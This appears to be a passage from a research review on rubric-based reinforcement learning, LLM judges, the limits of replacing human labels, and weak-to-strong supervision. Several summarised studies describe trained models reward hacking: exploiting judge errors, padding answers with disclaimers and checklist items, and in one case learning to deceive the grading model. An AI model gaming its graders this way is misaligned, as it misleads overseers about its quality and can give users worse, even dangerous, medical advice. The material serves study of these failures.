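| Auto-Rubric | 70 preference labels, from people or GPT-4 | Qwen3-32B wrote the rubric for the 8B judge |
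| RubricGen-4B | 19,000 rubrics by Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B wrote all the training rubrics |
| ROPD | A teacher's answers | The teacher supplied the answers |

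## What happens when a model is trained hard against an incomplete rubric

When Mei and colleagues ran their self-improvement loop for too many rounds, the policy's reward kept rising while its responses drifted away from the question. This is reward hacking, and with a rubric it can happen in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, in which case even a perfect judge would give a bad response a high score. A stronger judge should help with the first problem but can do little about the second if it follows the rubric.

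Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They used model-written rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, then graded the responses against the same rubrics.

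### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and checked how many of them the panel rejected. Let $w_{i,k}$ be the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members say the response fails it. Then

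$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. The rate also rose by about 25 points with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

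HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for roughly a third of some 53,000 cases. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the specific one. In the bicarbonate example, a judge making the third kind of mistake might accept any remark about adjusting the dose as a recommendation of 150 mEq. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, with a similar split among the three kinds.

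Some of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent mistakes may only be differences in judgment. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80 on a 100-point measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap between the two judges was four to six points on this ordinary test but much larger in training, where the policy is rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes.

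A rubric from a stronger model doesn't necessarily stop a policy from exploiting a weak judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and had it write rubrics for a Qwen3-14B judge. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9 out of 100 before fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-120B's scores, and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. But policies trained with the fine-tuned judge and its rubrics still learned to earn high rewards from that judge while scoring poorly with GPT-OSS-120B. In other runs, with judges that reasoned before scoring, policies learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B itself.

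In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge, such as a bonus for particular words. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the model it started from. When given the rubrics, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

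| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using the stronger judge for training reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which lost the least quality, won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it was trained from.

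The likely reason is that these rubrics mostly reward responses for including certain content. Criteria of this kind carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average medical response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Performance on the criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

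However, the rubric-free judges weren't neutral, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Changing such instructions can reverse a result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that one of their policies had a win rate against its starting model of 14.3% under these instructions and 65.2% under a different set. The exact percentages from the rubric-free judges therefore mean little. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because Mahmoud and colleagues also counted individual claims and found more false ones as training went on.

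### How adding up criteria rewards the wrong things

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria that doctors had written. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on for judging whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

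When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers trace this to the usual weighted sum of the criteria. If a response meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, raising $p_i$ adds to the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ at the rate $w_i / \sum_j w_j$, however hard the criterion is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning, while a reminder to drink fluids takes almost none. If the two criteria have equal weight, the policy can earn the same reward far more easily by including the reminder.

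The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, the four criteria on the formula and the dose could form one group worth 17 of the 22 points. The response that recommends the dangerous 780 mEq would then score 5/22, or 0.23, instead of 0.45.

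If the criteria hold independently, the benefit of improving on criterion $i$ in group $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria. If the other three each hold half the time, improving on the fourth pays half as much as under a plain sum. If they each hold 90% of the time, it pays almost three times as much. The policy gains little from scattered easy points and a lot from finishing a group.

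| Medical reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

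*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed missing criteria. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up their scores is part of the problem. Length alone explains little, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But most of the loss remains even with ProRubric, and missing criteria may well explain much of it. The groups' scores are still added together, and the original criteria don't penalise padding.

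The effect also depends on the subject. In a comparison of four areas, the usual sum of criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied all the criteria, including the doctors'.

Ryu and colleagues dealt with the omission more directly. Their judge splits a response into sentences and decides whether each one is factually correct and needed to satisfy the rubric. The share of sentences that pass both tests is the response's precision, and the reward combines precision with rubric coverage as F1 combines precision and recall. A medical policy trained on the ordinary rubric score won 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model. A policy trained on the combined reward won 68.0%, and its responses averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195. It won 84.8% under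 the second set of judging instructions, so this result doesn't depend on the wording of the instructions.

Adding two general criteria to each rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, produced a win rate of only 4.3%. A policy can make up for failing these two by meeting other criteria.

Checking each sentence for errors makes up for the writer's omissions only as far as the judge knows the subject.

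### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A rubric doesn't have to be right about every response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically that its mistakes about the best ones do most of the harm. In a standard model of reinforcement learning, training changes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ from $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

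where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller $\beta$ means harder training.

Suppose the reward is a response's rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained model's responses come from the top tenth by reward, and 0.7% come from the bottom half. Mistakes in the bottom half barely matter because the trained model hardly ever writes those responses.

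If the reward ranks the best 40% of responses in reverse order, then as training gets harder, the policy converges on responses that are really only at the 60th percentile, because those get the highest reward. By contrast, a reward that ranks the top 10% correctly gives nearly the best possible result at moderate training strength, even if it misjudges most other responses. The theorem assumes that the reward's mistakes depend only on how good a response is. But real rubrics also misjudge particular kinds of content, such as padding, which gives a policy more ways to exploit them.

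The starting model rarely produces excellent responses, so a rubric writer has few examples from which to learn what makes them better than good ones. The researchers therefore used responses from other models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it after comparing pairs of responses from either Gemini 2.5 Pro or the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows how often the models trained on health prompts with these rubrics beat Qwen3-8B. It also shows how often the rubrics picked the better of two responses by Qwen3-8B, which is stronger than the model that training started from.

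| Examples shown to the rubric writer | Policy's win rate | Rubric's accuracy on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| One pair from the weaker model | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| One pair from the stronger model | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from a range of strong models | 34.4% | 47.9% |

The researchers counted ties as mistakes, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 wrote every rubric, so the gains came from the examples rather than from a stronger writer. In one medical case, two strong responses had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging, because only one of them called for it. Policies trained on the better rubrics also took longer to decline in performance.

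GPT-4.1 also judged which policy's answer was better, so the comparison may have favoured rubrics that captured its own preferences. But HealthBench scores improved too, from 0.300 with no examples to 0.351 with the most varied examples.

A company with the world's most capable model can't get examples from a stronger one. It could sample many responses, let the model think for longer or have it rewrite its drafts, any of which should occasionally produce an excellent response. But the company would still have to recognise that response, which is what the rubric was meant to help it do.

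### A fixed rubric and an improving policy

A model-written rubric may become less useful for training as the policy improves. Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions, then edit each answer until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met only 11% of the expert criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.8-27B, there was no statistically significant gain. But answers edited to fail the model-written rubrics no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before.

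The rubric criteria that GPT-5.6-Terra already met overlapped a good deal with what the experts wanted, but the ones it failed mostly didn't. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to meet the failed criteria one at a time, 82% to 87% of the edits satisfied no further expert criterion. This suggests that a policy will meet the criteria the rubric shares with the experts fairly early, and that more and more of the remaining reward will then come from things the experts never asked for. However, the researchers didn't train a model to test this, and two of the other models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, didn't show the same difference between met and failed criteria.

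A fixed rubric can stay useful for longer if each training step uses only part of it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one general criterion then earns a reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

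Without dropout, the medical policy's score on a difficult part of HealthBench, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Its score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising, to 72%. Dropping out half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

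Stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout, but a developer needs a way to find the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score.

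Neither dropout nor this check can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end, so following the check would have meant continuing to train, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model to the trained one.

A rubric fixed in advance is therefore useful for only a limited amount of training, though a better judge, grouped criteria or dropout can extend it. The rubric can also be revised. *RubricArmor* repairs its defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. But revision can also fail. When Ryu and colleagues tried an existing method that adds criteria at every step, the policy won only 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues detected the decline with stronger judges, and *Scoring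 Higher, Answering Worse* used doctors' criteria kept out of training. Without a stronger judge or such criteria, a developer might see only the reward going up.

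## How many human labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it grades

A developer with no stronger judge can still pay people to grade responses. The obvious way to save money is to have them grade a small sample and let a model judge grade the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels by more than half. (A label here is a person's verdict that a response is right or wrong.)

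### Correcting many cheap grades with a few human ones

A fairly accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order if its scores aren't corrected. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two better models answer 85% and 90% correctly, and both are right wherever the judge is right. The judge marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ, so it gives the 85% model a score of 95% and the 90% model a score of 90%. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama answers 79% of MMLU correctly, but its ranking was far from the correct order.

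The standard correction, called prediction-powered inference, uses human labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. The judge grades a large number $N$ of responses. People grade a random sample of $n$ others, and the judge grades those too. With $s$ for the human grade and $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the estimate of the model's true score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

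Say the judge passes 70% of 100,000 responses. People pass 80% of a separate sample of 1,000, and the judge passes 72% of that sample. The judge is too strict by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 78%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. A refined version therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average, with the weight that gives the least variance. If judge grades are free and unlimited, the refined version is as precise as a human sample larger by the factor

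$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. A $\rho^2$ of 0.5 doubles the value of each human label.

A judge's grades can agree with the correct ones most of the time without being correlated with them. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its responses, the judge's grades match the correct ones 82% of the time and have no overall bias. But the correlation $\rho$ is zero, so the judge saves no human labels.

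### Why the saving stops at half

The theorem assumes that every grade is right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that people grade a random sample. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's responses are. It covers any estimate that is right on average and treats the judge as a black box.

In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased estimate is more precise than the refined correction. This limits the saving to at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 by checking every combination of error rates at which the correlation could peak. A shorter argument, close to the one they use for judges that report probabilities, goes as follows.

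Let $b$ be the share of the model's responses that are correct. Let $R$ be the probability that a response is correct given the judge's verdict, so $R$ has one value for a pass and another for a fail.

1. Before we see a verdict, the variance of a response's true grade is $b(1-b)$. Afterwards, the average variance is $\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]$. The ratio of the two is $1-\rho^2$.
2. Someone who guesses "right" for every response errs $1-b$ of the time. Following the judge's verdicts leads to at least as many errors, and so does reversing them. The verdicts therefore can't improve on that guess, and the smaller of $R$ and $1-R$ averages exactly $1-b$.
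3. The larger of $R$ and $1-R$ is at least one half, so their product is at least half the smaller one. That makes $\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]$ at least $(1-b)/2$.
4. Dividing by $b(1-b)$ gives

$$1-\rho^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2b} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \leq 2b \leq 2$$

A judge that is wrong as often as the model grades responses no more accurately than a rule that passes every response.

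If a model is right 80% of the time, 1,000 human labels alone give an estimate of its score with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Of the judges that are also right 80% of the time, the most useful is one that never passes a wrong response. Out of 1,000 responses, it passes 600, all of them right, and fails 400, of which 200 are right. Only the failed responses remain uncertain, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance falls from 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With this judge, 625 human labels give the same precision as 1,000 without it.

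The saving only approaches one half as both models approach perfection:

| Accuracy of both model and judge | Fewest human labels that match 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 833 |
| 80% | 625 |
| 90% | 556 |
| 95% | 526 |
| 99% | 505 |

These are best cases, since they assume unlimited judge grades and a judge with the most useful possible pattern of errors.

### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues used measured correlations to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate real models. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, the factor stayed below two, often well below it, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing two responses, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

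Letting the judge report probabilities instead of a plain right or wrong raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 graded Claude, the stronger model, on MMLU, the factor was below two in each of the 57 subjects.

Each MMLU judge answered the question itself instead of assessing the response, and a response counted as right if it matched the judge's answer. Grading was therefore exactly as hard as answering, which suits the theorem but may understate what a judge can do when it can follow someone else's reasoning. All of these models are also at least two years old, which doesn't affect the theorem, but the typical saving may have changed.

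*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a 2026 guide to mixed human and model grading, recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4. It estimates that using a judge at that threshold is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. By the inequality above, a judge no better than the model it grades can reach 0.4 only if that model is right at least 83% of the time.

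### Errors that the judge and the model share

A judge can save even fewer labels when it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose that on the yes-or-no questions, the judge is right 80% of the time and the model 90%. If their errors are independent, the developer can use 832 human labels instead of 1,000. If the judge is right only where the model is also right, it passes all of the model's mistakes, and the responses it fails are all correct. The developer then needs 988 labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that when errors are nested in this way, the factor can never exceed 1.125, so the developer would need at least 889 labels.

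To measure how alike real models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 for matching right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for matching wrong ones, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28. Like Cohen's kappa, $\kappa_p$ is 0 at chance and 1 at complete agreement.

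Goel and colleagues had nine judges, without an answer key, grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured how similar the models were to the judges on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

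Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. This held even for pairs of models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend on other data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Their judges also overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, the pattern most likely to hide progress in the strongest models.

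Recent models show no sign of reversing this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that $k$ judges are worth, given an average error correlation $\bar{\rho}$, is

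$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

which gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4, for the three. Ten judgments from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three frontier judges alone (93.3%). A panel's agreement is therefore a poor substitute for human labels.

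*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges applying a rubric shared errors, and that these shared errors persisted with each vendor's more capable models.

### Correcting bias without human labels

Some methods try to do without human labels by estimating a judge's bias from its own verdicts. A judge may favour long responses, for instance, so a statistician might model its choice between responses $a$ and $b$ as

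$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a response's quality, $x$ is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The hope is to estimate $c$ and remove it.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can't work. Adding some amount to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting the same amount from $c$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A judge that overrates elaborate responses therefore looks identical to a fair judge that has seen higher-quality elaborate responses. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about $c$, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

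The software still returns a "debiased" score, but only under the assumption that elaboration is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues designed a test so that this assumption held, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that GPT-4o-mini identified from 56% to 76%. With real news summaries, where people did prefer longer ones, it lowered the equivalent share from 52% to 43%.

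Most frontier judges in the study found all five best answers without any correction. But they only had to check short factual statements and were tested on just a few sets of answers, so the result is weak evidence about bias on material a judge doesn't understand.

The developer can measure the bias by giving the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, since any preference between the two can't reflect quality. This works only if someone has thought of the bias and can vary the feature that triggers it without changing the content. Rewording an answer would not reveal a factual error in the judge's grading, such as relying on the wrong dose of bicarbonate.

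Otherwise, the developer needs outside labels, although a few may be enough to decide whether a correction is safe. Xu and colleagues applied the length correction only if the corrected scores agreed with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With ten or more labels, this test never led them to apply the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, they applied it in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

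### What the limit leaves open

The theorem covers only estimates that are right on average, so a method with a little bias but less noise can do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. The best version had up to 30% less mean squared error than the strongest alternative, roughly the effect of 43% more labels. The gains were largest with few human labels, when a wrong range is also hardest to notice.

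The limit also assumes that people grade a random sample, but a developer could instead choose the most informative responses for them to grade. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a cheaper model to choose the responses, but this worked no better than random selection when that model was too weak for the task. Adaptive sampling also doesn't remove the need for human grading. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), human grading could gradually fall to zero if the judge were perfect, but it has to continue with real judges.

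A larger saving requires a judge that errs less often than the model. If the judge makes half as many errors, the cap on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, so 250 human labels could replace 1,000. If it makes a tenth as many, 50 could be enough. A judge can have this advantage when it has an answer key or when the task is easier to check than to do, and a good rubric might also provide it.

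The theorem is about how precisely a judge's grades can measure a model's average score, so it doesn't cover training either. A weak judge's labels may be too unreliable to measure that score well but still teach a stronger model something, if the stronger model doesn't copy all of their errors.

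## GPT-2 supervising GPT-4: the first weak-to-strong experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave this line of research its name and basic design. It tested how many of a weak model's errors a stronger model copies when it trains on the weak model's labels, using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The stronger model nearly always ended up more accurate than the model that had labelled its training data. The effect was smallest on reward modelling, the task closest to grading.

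The experiments date from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so we can't infer from their numbers how well a weak model would supervise one of today's strongest models.

### Why a small model stood in for people

Burns and colleagues were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones. But a future model might write a million lines of code that no programmer could follow, and a person's judgment of whether that code was safe would be a weak label.

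Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on in 2023. Earlier researchers had either treated the problem of supervising one theoretically or studied people supervising models less capable than themselves. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the paper, proposes an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman one. The researchers can check the result against correct answers withheld from the large model. They also need no human graders, so they can repeat the experiment cheaply with any pair of models.

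Each experiment involves three models:

1. The *weak teacher* is a small model that trains on correct labels for half of the data. It then labels the other half, making some mistakes.
2. The *strong student* is a large model that trains on the teacher's labels and never sees the correct ones.
3. The *strong ceiling* is a copy of the large model that trains on correct labels. Its score is an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

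The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

Burns and colleagues used a series of models built like GPT-4 and trained on the same text, the largest with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They call some of the small ones "GPT-2-level", so "GPT-2 supervising GPT-4" is shorthand, and GPT-2 itself was not used. All the models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

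### Language, chess and preferences

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, science and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. In chess, the models had to name the best move in a puzzle position. The teacher learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. For reward modelling, the models predicted which of two responses people had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT.

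| Task | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels | Remedy that helped most | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | confidence loss | from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess | near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | bootstrapping | higher PGR, especially for large students |
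| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the text of the conversations | 10 to 20 points higher |

On the language tasks, a larger student recovered more of the gap, but in chess, a larger student with the same teacher recovered less, and accuracy levelled off as the student grew.

PGR measures progress from the teacher's score, so it doesn't show whether the teacher's labels made the student better than it already was. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no chess training beyond the games in its pretraining data. On many of the seven language tasks the researchers tried, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well for the largest models as training on thousands. The largest models evidently had most of the knowledge already, and training only had to bring it out.

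Another chess experiment is relevant to supervisors who can judge only easy cases. The researchers trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### How the confidence loss works

Plain training rewards the student for matching its teacher, so a student trained perfectly on unlimited data would reproduce the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the teacher was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once.

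Their main remedy changes the target that the student learns to match. If $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes" that the student gives for question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's, the student minimises

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. The term $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's answer counts.

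Suppose the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3 and the student puts it at 0.8. In plain training the target is 0.3, which pulls the student towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which makes the student slightly more confident in "yes". The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn the task from the teacher's labels before its own predictions begin to outweigh them.

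With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In their recorded talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*, Burns and Izmailov (2024) give an example task on which a GPT-2-level teacher was right about 62% of the time and the GPT-4 ceiling was about 90%. They describe datasets on which the student came close to that ceiling with a teacher of roughly this accuracy. The student also agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

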